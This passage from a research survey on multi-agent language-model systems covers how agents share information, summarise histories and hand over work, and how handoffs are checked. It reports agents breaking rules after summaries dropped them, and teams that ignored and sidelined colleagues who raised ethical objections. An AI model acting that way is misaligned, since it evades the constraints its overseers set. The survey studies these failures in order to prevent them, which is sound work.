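The last row shows that both models can combine these facts once they are in the conversation. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at bringing facts out, not at reasoning about them. That seems right for GPT-4.1, but the second row suggests an additional cause for Gemini. The extra agent could repeat only what others had already said, yet accuracy rose by 54 points, so Gemini agents had probably heard many of the facts they needed without using them. The summaries may also have prompted agents to mention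 what was missing. Gemini's starting score is oddly low, given that it reached 55.0% on the full benchmark, so a gain of this size may not be typical.

These changes don't distinguish between failing to tell and failing to ask, because agents don't need to do either when a program discloses everything. Different prompts give a little more evidence. On the three tasks that people had also tried, GPT-4.1 agents scored 36.7% when told that others might have different information and 46.7% when told to share everything, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts. Knowing that information is unevenly spread evidently isn't enough to make these agents collect it, although the lead agents studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues did contact the right agent once they knew who held the documents.

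In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures to how agents weigh the messages they receive. They divided the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. Across 1,620 runs with three open-weight models, average success ranged from 8.2% to 36.9%. Splitting the data hurt performance even in teams of two. On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80.0% of the time as a single agent with all the data and 41.0% as a team of two. With the larger amount of data used for teams of 50, the single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time and the team never did.

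The researchers argue that agents collect the information they need and then fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that teams often earned partial credit for wrong answers. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88.0% for partial correctness and 62.0% for success. This evidence is indirect, since a team can also be partly right because it received only part of the data.

The logs provide a more direct test, with mixed results. In 86 of about 301 classified runs, the log showed that an agent had received all the data and still got the answer wrong. One agent submitted 619 when the answer was 620. In 112 runs, an agent answered before it had heard from enough colleagues, which is a failure to collect the data rather than to combine it. In one of these runs, the agent had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. Some runs had both problems.

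The two benchmarks' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. HiddenBench agents don't know that their facts differ, and they need only a simple inference once they have all the facts. Silo-Bench agents know that each holds a share of the data, and they have much more of it to process. These differences probably explain why disclosure is the main obstacle in HiddenBench and calculation is a larger one in Silo-Bench. The tracer logs from Mazumder and colleagues separate the causes most clearly, since they show whether a given string reached the merging agent. But they don't measure how well agents ask for missing information, because the agents had no reason to request a string they didn't know existed.

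### Whether agents keep track of what others know

An agent needs some idea of what other agents know to ask them useful questions. Cemri and colleagues suggested that many failures between agents come from a weakness in this ability. To find clear cases, Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined 242 runs from Cemri and colleagues' dataset that had at least one inter-agent failure label. They kept the runs in which an agent ignored something another agent knew, believed or intended, and the log showed what the first agent should have done instead.

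Only 39 runs, or 16%, qualified. In one of them, a coding agent put a full clock time in a schedule field that accepts only a whole hour. The testing agent began scheduling without checking which format the field required. Of the 39 runs, 28 used the MetaGPT framework with GPT-4o.

The low share weakens the idea that most inter-agent failures come from misjudging what others know. It isn't a rate of such misjudgements, because some runs had several plausible explanations and in others the log may not have shown what the colleague knew. The researchers also excluded 258 runs before this count because the "colleague" in them only executed code.

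Ishfaq and Melo then tried to train a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the 39 cases. The training hardly changed the model's weights, so the trained and untrained versions gave identical answers and each passed 2 of 28 test questions. The scoring also counted overlapping words, which can pass a wrong answer or fail a correct one that is worded differently. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents can learn this skill, and it is a poor measure of how well they do it now.

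Earlier work that Ishfaq and Melo cite gives better evidence of a weakness. The models in that work correctly answered more than 80% of questions about a shared environment but fewer than 40% of those that required working out what a partner knew.

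## Passing the full record, a summary, a form or only the files

A sender that can't tell what the receiver needs could send everything. In theory, the full record is always at least as good as a note written from it, but models sometimes do worse with the full record because they don't make full use of a long one. Much of the disagreement about how agents should hand over work, and whether they should divide it at all, is about how large this effect is.

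### Why a note can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, to agents. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full record and $M$ a note made only from that record. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising a record or copying it into a form can keep or lose information about the answer, but can't add any.

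In the billing migration, suppose finance is equally likely to have approved the switch or not. The record shows whether it did, so it holds one bit of information about the approval. The note is worded the same either way, so it holds none, and a receiver that has to judge from the note alone will be wrong half the time.

Tran and Kiela then turn the inequality into a statement about errors. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any decision rule can reach when it sees only $X$. An agent with the full record could always write the note itself, ignore everything else and decide as the receiver would have done. It would then make exactly the receiver's errors, so the best rule for the record can't be worse than the best rule for the note:

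$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

$P_e(C)$ is the error rate of the best possible reader, and a language model falls short of that, so the inequality doesn't show that a real receiver does worse with a note than with the full record. If $\tilde{C}$ is what the model effectively takes in from the record, the inequality guarantees that neither $\tilde{C}$ nor the note $M$ holds more information than $C$, but it doesn't determine which of the two holds more.

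A note can be easier to use than a full log, even when both give the same information. Suppose one test out of 10,000 has failed. The full log and the note "test 7,312 failed" both identify it, but a model has to search the log to find it.

The inequality also assumes that the receiver has no other source of information. A receiver that can run the tests or ask finance may learn things that were never in the sender's record. *PACE* (2026) lists separate tools, divided contexts and sandboxed execution among the conditions that can let several agents get around the limit.

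### Questions that come after the note

A sender usually writes its note before anyone knows what the receiver will need to look up. Tirmazi and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to one-way communication, so known lower limits on communication also apply to such notes.

In one of their examples, an agent scans a repository and records which outside packages it uses. Someone later asks whether any of these packages appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could name any package, so the summary has to determine the whole set of dependencies exactly. With $N$ dependencies and $U$ possible packages, this takes at least

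$$\log_2\binom{U}{N} \ge N\log_2\frac{U}{N}$$

bits. For 1,000 dependencies out of a million possible packages, the minimum is about 10,000 bits. A summary that names only the main dependencies will be shorter, but it will give a wrong answer to some later question.

A rule such as "wait for finance's approval" takes only a few words, so this theorem doesn't explain why summaries omit it. The limit matters when a receiver may ask about any of thousands of details and the sender can't predict which.

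Tirmazi and colleagues also measured how close a deployed system comes to the limit. They gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address was on the list. The service returned summaries of about 14,000 bits, or slightly less than one bit per address.

Using these summaries, the model got between 50.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrong in three runs, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact data structure for this kind of question, would be wrong about a third of the time. With the whole list in its context, the model was wrong 2% of the time.

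The summaries described the collection by general topics such as phishing pages, family-history sites and Canadian hockey, and the model wrote in them that its answers would be unreliable. The task is unusual, and a model can't reasonably be expected to compute a Bloom filter in prose, but summarizing an inventory, a list of test results or a table of permissions poses much the same problem on a smaller scale.

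For material like this, the sender can save the list to a file and put the file's location in the note. The receiver can then search the original, so nothing is lost as long as the receiver can open the file and realises that it should. The PaperBench runs described earlier suggest that it may not realise this.

### What current tools carry forward

Tirmazi and colleagues divide compaction methods into selection, which keeps some items and discards the rest, and generation, which writes a new message. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have a model summarise the history. Claude Code first tries steps that take less computation, such as compressing large tool outputs. OpenCode can delete old tool outputs as well as summarise. LangChain, a widely used toolkit, has a function that drops whole messages, such as the oldest.

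Generating a new message can take fewer bits than selecting items to copy. To record which of 1,024 known items are present, a new message needs one bit per item, or 1,024 bits. A method that can only copy items needs up to 10,240 bits, because each item takes ten bits to name. However, selection keeps the original wording of any constraint it passes on, such as an approval rule, while a summary can include the rule but weaken it.

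By default, Anthropic's kit gives a subagent only its parent's prompt, while OpenAI's passes on the whole conversation. A developer who moves a design from one kit to the other may therefore change what information the receiving agent gets without changing any of the instructions.

### Four ways to hand over half-finished code

KC and Budathoki compared all four forms of handoff on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software. Each task was rated at 15 minutes to four hours of work. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B started each task, and the researchers froze its files at up to three points: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed, and after the first edit made in response to a failure.

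This produced 181 handoff points. Three models each took over from every point with each form of handoff, for 2,172 runs. Every receiver had the original task and the same files, so only the account of the earlier work differed. In the table, an event is one model action or one tool result.

| Receiver and form | Tasks solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen, files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
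| Qwen, full record | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Qwen, summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Qwen, structured form | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma, files only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| Gemma, full record | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| Gemma, summary | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
| Gemma, structured form | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
| Devstral, files only | 34.3% | 175 | 3,940,000 |
| Devstral, full record | 49.2% | 73 | 1,660,000 |
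| Devstral, summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2,300,000 |
| Devstral, structured form | 44.8% | 125 | 2,300,000 |

Giving receivers any account of the earlier work, rather than only the files, cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. Receivers with only the files had to work out why the sender had changed them and repeat tests the sender had already run.

The full record made the first prompt much longer, but receivers needed fewer steps. Over the whole takeover, Gemma and Devstral used fewer tokens with the full record than with either kind of note. Only Qwen used fewer with notes.

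These counts leave out the tokens used to write the notes, which were probably few. Reading an 80,000-character log once takes roughly 20,000 tokens, while notes lowered the receivers' median use by more than 400,000 tokens.

KC and Budathoki also used Gemma and Devstral as senders, which increased the experiment to 510 handoff points and 6,120 runs. The same pattern appeared, with the full record reducing median events in all nine pairings of sender and receiver.

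### Whether the notes helped receivers succeed

The effect on solved tasks is less certain. The full record raised the share solved by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, and each increase was statistically significant on its own. Notes raised it by 1.1 to 10.5 points, but the increase was significant only for Devstral. KC and Budathoki didn't correct for making nine comparisons. With a strict correction (Bonferroni), only Devstral's three increases would remain significant.

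Part of Devstral's improvement came from preserving solutions that already worked. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the sender's files already passed the official tests, and the receiver only had to avoid breaking them. Devstral ended with a working solution in 77.0% of these cases with the files alone and in 98.4% with a summary.

Those cases account for 13 of the 17 extra tasks that Devstral solved with summaries, as calculated from the published rates. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished, the summary raised Devstral's success rate only from 13.6% to 16.4%, a gain of three tasks. The summary apparently helped this model mainly by keeping it from undoing correct work.

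On unfinished work, Gemma solved 23.6% of tasks with the full record, 17.3% with only the files, 16.4% with the structured form and 15.5% with a summary. The last three results differ by only one or two tasks, which is too few to show that notes do harm, but there is no sign that notes helped either.

The structured form did no better than free text overall. The two were within 1.2 points of each other for every receiver, and receivers needed slightly more events with the form. In one task, only the receiver with the structured form succeeded, because the form listed the bug, the relevant test and the sender's doubts about its partial fix. In another, the form left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the receiver failed, while those with the summary and the full record succeeded.

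KC and Budathoki also read some of the runs and found that some notes described the work in general terms but left out an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. Some receivers trusted the sender's interpretation too much and continued with an approach that didn't work. Receivers given full records spent effort separating old failures from useful evidence.

Receivers with only the files struggled most after a failed test, since the files don't show what failed or what the sender had tried in response. At those 31 handoff points, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with only the files and 38.7% with either the full record or a summary. Gemma, however, solved fewer with a summary (32.3%) than with only the files (38.7%).

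The experiment can show little about lost constraints or caveats, because a task counts as solved if the code passes the official tests, and a receiver can pass them after ignoring an approval rule. The results apply mainly to facts that a receiver can rediscover, with some effort, by inspecting the files. The approval in the billing migration can't be rediscovered this way.

### Whether to divide the work at all

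If the full record is best in theory, one agent that never hands anything over should do at least as well as a team. Teams have often looked better in tests, but they also tend to use more computation. Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributes much of the advantage of multi-agent systems to this extra computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's figure of 15 times as many tokens.

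Tran and Kiela therefore gave single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on questions that require linking several facts. In the team design closest to a chain of handoffs, a planner divided the question into steps, a series of workers passed messages forward and a final agent combined the results.

With limits of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent averaged 41.8% to 42.7% correct, while the chain averaged 37.9% to 38.9%. Other designs came closer to the single agent. For example, debating agents, which each answer the whole question, reached 42.0% at 5,000 tokens, compared with the single agent's 42.7%.

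Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that lost messages explain only part of the difference. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the chain got wrong. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101, it never appeared in the reasoning, perhaps because a clue was lost between workers or because the workers searched badly. The single agent also left out a right answer that appeared in its reasoning in 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain got right, so an answer can get lost without a handoff.

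Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that teams become competitive when a single agent can't use its context well. They damaged the context given to Qwen3-30B in several ways. The chain did better than the single agent when they masked 70% of the words or replaced them with random ones. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent still did better. Irrelevant sentences probably resemble a long agent log more than random words do, so this experiment gives only limited support for dividing ordinary work among agents.

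### When a fresh agent does better

Anchan and Sen (2026) model both effects together in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. An agent that keeps its whole history makes more mistakes as that history grows, and a team loses something at every handoff. They give a step that fails with probability $\varepsilon$ a penalty of $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, so that penalties add up over a task.

Suppose each step adds $k$ tokens to the history, and each token in the context adds $\lambda$ to the cost of a step. At step $t$, a single agent carries $k(t-1)$ more tokens than at its first step. Over $L$ steps, this adds

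$$\lambda k\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

to its total cost. A team that uses a new agent for every step avoids this. It instead has $L-1$ handoffs, each with a cost $h$ for lost information and $\lambda s$ for reading a note of $s$ tokens. The team therefore does better when

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

The harm from a growing history rises roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the harm from handoffs rises in proportion to the number of steps. Anchan and Sen's illustration uses $k = 400$, $s = 300$, $\lambda = 0.000005$ and $h = 0.02$, which gives $L > 21.5$, so the team does better from 22 steps onwards. If a longer context does no harm, $\lambda$ is zero and the team never does better, which agrees with Tran and Kiela's theoretical result.

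Anchan and Sen tested the model by having gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions gave only the ID of an earlier transaction, up to twelve steps back, so the agent needed to know that transaction's amount. The single agent worked in one long conversation. In the team, a new agent took over every five transactions and received a short note with the balance, any amounts on hold and the last twelve transactions.

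| Transactions | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, team |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

They also compared the full conversation with notes directly, on separate ledgers. After twelve transactions, an agent handled the next five with either the whole conversation or a note. It failed on 5.2% of steps with the conversation and on 1.8% to 3.2% with notes, depending on their length. (These figures exclude percentage fees, which go wrong whenever the previous balance is wrong.) This model used the information in the notes better, even though they contained less of it.

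However, the notes were close to ideal, because the researchers knew that no transaction referred back more than twelve steps and told the sender exactly what to record. In ordinary work, the sender has to guess what will matter. The team of agents also generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly because it had to write notes, though the totals were nearly equal on the longest.

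The experiment used one small model on a low reasoning setting, and a stronger model may handle a long history much better. The estimated loss from a handoff was too uncertain to rule out zero. Anchan and Sen predicted from separate measurements that the team would start to do better at about 10 transactions, but they tested only longer ledgers, so they haven't observed the switch.

A fresh start doesn't remove mistakes already in the note. Once an agent in the team had the balance wrong, its successors calculated later fees from the wrong amount. The share of wrong fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. Notes almost always copied the balance correctly in the separate test, so the wrong fees came mostly from an earlier error that was copied accurately.

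### Instructions that stay in the record

A long record can also make a model less likely to follow an instruction that is still in it. In an earlier pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The system prompt, placed before that text, asked for the answer on a final line in a fixed format. Arithmetic errors stayed at about 5% at every length, but the share of replies without the required line rose from zero to 25.5%. Of the 51 replies that lacked the line at the longest length, 47 had the right number.

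This agrees with the CONPACT results described earlier, so the few binding conditions are worth repeating next to the task even when the receiver gets the full record.

### Which tasks survive being divided

Broader comparisons suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the task. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automated multi-agent frameworks mostly did worse than sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common one. But on a task with long tables of prices and transactions, a division of work designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. It gave each investor's data to separate agents and coordinated them with ordinary software. The same design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6.

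They also cite work by Meyerson and colleagues that divided the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs, into a million single steps and finished without an error. Each agent passed on the positions of all the discs. A short, exact description of the current state is enough here because no later move depends on how the discs got there. Software projects and office work can seldom be described so compactly, because a past approval or a failed attempt can still matter.

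Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four team designs in 260 configurations, using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. The best team scored 80.8% above the single agent, on financial analysis with a central coordinator. The worst scored 70.0% below it, on a planning task where each step depends on earlier ones. They write that teams face a "coordination tax" because they have to compress the overall context into messages.

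Information lost in messages between workers can't be the main reason for the worst result, because that result came from a design in which agents work independently, without messaging each other, and a final step combines their outputs. Kim and colleagues also point out that teams split a fixed token budget, so each agent has fewer tokens to work with. Every team design did at least 39% worse than the single agent on planning, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that drop came from lost information and how much from smaller budgets.

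Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance ($R^2 = 0.373$), though it picked the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. They found that teams tended not to help once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task set. That threshold comes from 2025 models and may have changed since.

### Broader concerns that don't reach the parts

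Dividing work among agents can improve a result on the measure the user asked for but make it worse in other ways. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical conduct. Ten of the tasks were to write business proposals, such as a plan to increase a bank's profits. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

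With Claude Opus 4.1, proposals from teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than proposals from single agents. A model graded the proposals against principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical. Single agents refused more often, but 78% of the difference remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

Shen and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that subagents considered only their own part of the work, and that teams tended to drop any constraint the manager hadn't written into an assignment. In the news task, maximising views favoured misinformation. The single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs. Teams relied on a language model in 37 of 50 runs and almost never added explicit safeguards.

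This differs from the loss of an approval rule because every subagent was the same model and presumably still had the general principles from its training. But a narrow assignment can hide the facts that would make those principles relevant. For example, an agent that prepares only a financial projection may never learn how the plan would treat customers.

Concerns also disappeared after agents had raised them. In the consultancy tasks, some agents emailed ethical objections to their colleagues, who ignored the objections and left the objectors out of later emails. The agent that wrote the final proposal was therefore less likely to receive the objections.

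The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the original model and a newer one.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two settings. In the news task, single agents and teams both became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the required format, so neither is a good test of whether dividing the work causes the problem.

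## Checking and repairing a handoff

A check can find a mistake in a handoff note only by comparing the note with a source that doesn't contain the same mistake. The source can be the sender's record, the current state of the files or database, a separate copy of the rules, or the sender's answer to a question. Each comparison catches only some losses.

### Comparing the note with the record

The most direct check is to look in the log for support for each claim in the note, as FaithDetector does for work reports. If each claim links to its evidence, the checker doesn't have to search the whole log. *EAIR* (2026) tested such links in the reports of an agent that audits other agents' logs. When the report format required citations, 80 of the auditor's 81 findings pointed to an identifiable step in the log. With a simple free-text prompt, 42 of the same model's 87 findings did.

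The links hardly changed what the auditor detected: it found all 44 planted failures with the required format and 43 with free text. A working link shows that the cited step exists, but not that it supports the claim.

Checking a note's claims one by one can't reveal what the note leaves out; that takes a list of what it should contain. For their coding sessions, Salle and colleagues had a person validate the list of 269 constraints. A judging model that saw only the list and the summary then had to give a verdict on each constraint and quote the passage that preserved it. The summaries lost about 50 constraints but contradicted only 3, so checking their claims alone would have missed nearly all the losses. Liu's fact-by-fact grading and the tracer strings in converging networks also depended on researchers knowing in advance what to look for.

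Some ordinary tasks come with a list of details that the handoff must preserve. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator delegates coding to a subagent that sees only what the orchestrator writes. The finished program has to use exact field names, such as "file_name" and "file_data", so software can search the code for them. Programs affected by lost interface details averaged 0.18 on compliance, and the rest averaged 0.44, though harder jobs may have caused some of that difference. The orchestrator's instructions called for clear descriptions and relevant context but did not require it to copy the interface word for word.

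A judging model can also be unreliable even when it has the right list. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) had three models judge whether summaries had kept a rule. Pairs of judges agreed on 62% to 83% of cases, and one judge labelled every summary as having dropped the rule. That judge would send every good note back for repair, so developers should first test a checker on notes they know to be complete.

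### Comparing the note with the world

A receiver can also ignore the sender's account and inspect the result. It can count the rows in a table, rerun the tests or open the files. This catches errors the sender made before writing the note. Comparing the note with the record may miss these errors if the record contains them too.

Robotics offers a clear example because a robot's position either suits the next action or doesn't. *DeepInsight II* (2026) examines handoffs between skills, such as navigating to a person and then greeting them. Its system compares the state the first skill declares with a state reconstructed independently. Fixed rules check positions and controls, and a model assesses what the scene looks like. If the evidence is insufficient, the system does not name a cause.

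False alarms were rare in a small test of another robot verifier. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), human reviewers judged 20 of the 21 failures the verifier flagged to be real. But the robots completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. With so many real failures, even a verifier that flagged nearly everything would raise few false alarms.

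Rerunning the sender's test can repeat the sender's mistake. The agent that tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real software would have got the same reassuring result if it had rerun the test. A better check is to work from the original requirement and test with the real software. Checking also takes time, and a receiver that rechecks everything redoes much of the work the note was meant to save.

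Inspecting the world is least useful for constraints, since a rule such as finance's approval leaves no trace in the billing database.

### Copying rules around the summary

A program can protect a rule from the summariser by storing it separately and inserting its exact words again after every compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning. The experiment covered nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company and a $100 spending limit. Each of seven models received a request to break each rule in three separate runs, which gave 189 runs per condition.

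No agent broke a rule that was still in its full history. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. Pinning the rule brought the figure back to zero and used about 47 tokens per compaction. It also worked when the program inserted 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one.

A repeated prohibition could have made agents too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague. Agents completed 99% of these actions when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the full history.

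In one part of the experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it, as in a handoff between different models. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Violation rates with DeepSeek's summaries also depended on the receiver, ranging from 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 93% for DeepSeek itself. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the differences are large enough to suggest that a receiver that usually follows the rules can't be relied on to make up for a poor summary.

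Pinning can protect only rules stated in the instructions. It can't protect an unwritten expectation or a caveat that arises during the work, such as "I checked only 2% of refunds".

A pinned rule also works only if the agent obeys it. Software that checks permission when an agent requests an action is a stronger safeguard. Sun and colleagues tested a simulated lookup that did this, and it stopped every forbidden action even though the notes stayed damaged. But somebody must first translate the rule into a condition that software can test.

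### Typed contracts and the cost of translating a rule

A typed contract holds every handoff note to a schema. On its own, it has an inconsistent effect on whether rules survive. Wang, Goyal and colleagues compared formats using their survival score, where 1 means full preservation:

| Format of the note | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 |
| Free text, with an instruction to keep the restrictions | 0.959 | 0.949 |
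| Template divided into sections | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Typed schema | 0.938 | 0.834 |

The schema did better than free text with one model and worse with the other. The simpler template did better than the schema with both models.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking adds more than structure does. In its invented office tasks, an orchestrator reads a request with two firm requirements, some preferences and a withdrawn draft rule. Two workers propose settings, and a merging agent decides. The paper also studied deliberate tampering, but the results below come from runs without an attacker.

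In the most elaborate version, the orchestrator quotes each requirement exactly from the request and writes a testable condition for it. A program discards any condition whose quotation isn't in the request and tests the final decision against the rest. If the decision fails, the merging agent can repair it once. If it fails again, the system makes no decision. In a simpler version, a language model checks the decision against a JSON note.

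| Model and form of handoff | Correct decision | Requirement broken | No decision |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-8B, free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, JSON and model checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotations and program | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, JSON | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, JSON and model checker | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
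| gpt-oss-20b, quotations and program | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b, JSON | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| gemma-4-12b, JSON and model checker | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| gemma-4-12b, quotations and program | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

For Qwen, the program prevented most violations but produced only two more correct decisions in 48 tasks than plain JSON did. It mainly replaced bad decisions with no decision, which is an improvement if a person can step in. The other two models rarely broke requirements with plain JSON, and the program made their results worse. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator produced no usable list of conditions in 8 of 36 tasks.

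The translation caused the problem. Of the 139 items that Qwen's orchestrator extracted and the program accepted, 54 were preferences that the orchestrator had written as firm requirements. The program then enforced these mistakes. When the researchers supplied a correct list, violations fell to zero and correct decisions rose to 60.4%. A second model that sees only the same note has a similar weakness, because it can't notice that a requirement is missing if it has never seen that requirement.

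With Qwen, the model checker also had a false-alarm rate 43 percentage points higher than the program's, measured on 28 decisions that met every requirement. With the other two models, the difference was close to zero. In Qwen's runs, the program used 22% more tokens than plain JSON, mostly because later prompts included the longer list. The model checker used 52% more.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues added a software check that searches the request for words such as "must", "only" and "never" and stops the process if the list of requirements doesn't cover every sentence containing them. Together with several related checks, it reduced violations from 14.6% to zero for Qwen, from 11.1% to 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to zero for gemma-4-12b.

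The checks refused 22 of Qwen's 48 requests. Seven refusals prevented a violation, four blocked a correct decision, and the other 11 were in runs that would have ended without a decision anyway. The test favours the method because one generator wrote all the requests in similar sentences, whereas a person might write "hold off until finance is happy", which contains none of the warning words.

### Questions before the work continues

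A receiver that notices a gap can ask about it. *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small separate model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to word it.

The researchers sorted the faulty messages in 824 logs into four types: missing details, names that no longer refer to the same thing, wrong intermediate results, and work given to an unsuitable agent. They then trained the small model to imitate a stronger one. In a second stage, they rewarded it when one question resolved the problem and when the team's final answer was right, and penalized it when it had to ask again.

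Feedback on individual questions was important during training. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, a team with the fully trained model scored 83.6%, compared with 79.7% when training rewarded only the final answer and 79.0% without any questions.

Across four multi-agent frameworks, AgentAsk raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions raised accuracy by 4.40 to 4.69 points, but cost much more. The table shows results for one framework on school mathematics problems.

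| Who asks the questions | Accuracy | Added delay | Added cost |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Nobody | 93.26% | | |
| AgentAsk | 94.86% | 8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.10% | 29% | 34.0% |

AgentAsk judged one question to be enough for 82.5% of missing details and 58.3% of confused references, but these rates don't measure whether the answers were right. The extra model also rechecks the work, which may account for some of the gain.

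The benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and none tests whether a team keeps to an approval rule. This gap matters because a receiver usually asks a question when it suspects something is wrong, and "Validation: passed" gives it no reason to ask how many refunds the sender checked. A fixed question at every handoff, such as "What am I not allowed to do yet?", would avoid this problem, although AgentAsk doesn't test one.

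A related method is to have the receiver restate the task. If the receiver writes "I will switch production now", a sender that still has the original instructions can object. Restatement should expose misreadings well, and omissions too if the sender notices what is missing. If the sender's compaction has already removed the rule, the method fails and the question has to go back to the user. *MAC* (2025) addresses that situation with a system that decides whether a supervisor or a specialist agent should ask the user.

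### Finding the agent and step at fault

When a run has already failed, developers want to know where it went wrong. Who&When, a dataset from 2025, made this a measurable task. It contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state the definition formally. Let $\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}$ be the run as it would have gone with step $i$ corrected, and let $Z = 0$ mean success. The decisive step is then

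$$i^* = \min\{\,i : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0\,\}$$

This is the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. It may come long before the error becomes visible.

Early methods gave a model the log and asked it to identify the cause of the failure. EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, works backwards from the visible failure through the steps that supplied the information behind it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate causes. A model then judges, without rerunning the task, which correction would have made the run succeed.

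| Method | Agent, 58 hand-built runs | Step, 58 hand-built runs | Agent, 126 generated runs | Step, 126 generated runs |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log in one prompt (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The simple prompt did worse than chance at finding the step in the generated runs. The 2026 methods are much better, but even EMFA picks the wrong step in half of the generated runs and two thirds of the hand-built ones. It beat CHIEF by only two runs on the hand-built set, so the ranking is uncertain. EMFA did best with GPT-4o, an old model. With three newer open models, it found the step in 25% to 29% of hand-built runs and about 40% of generated ones.

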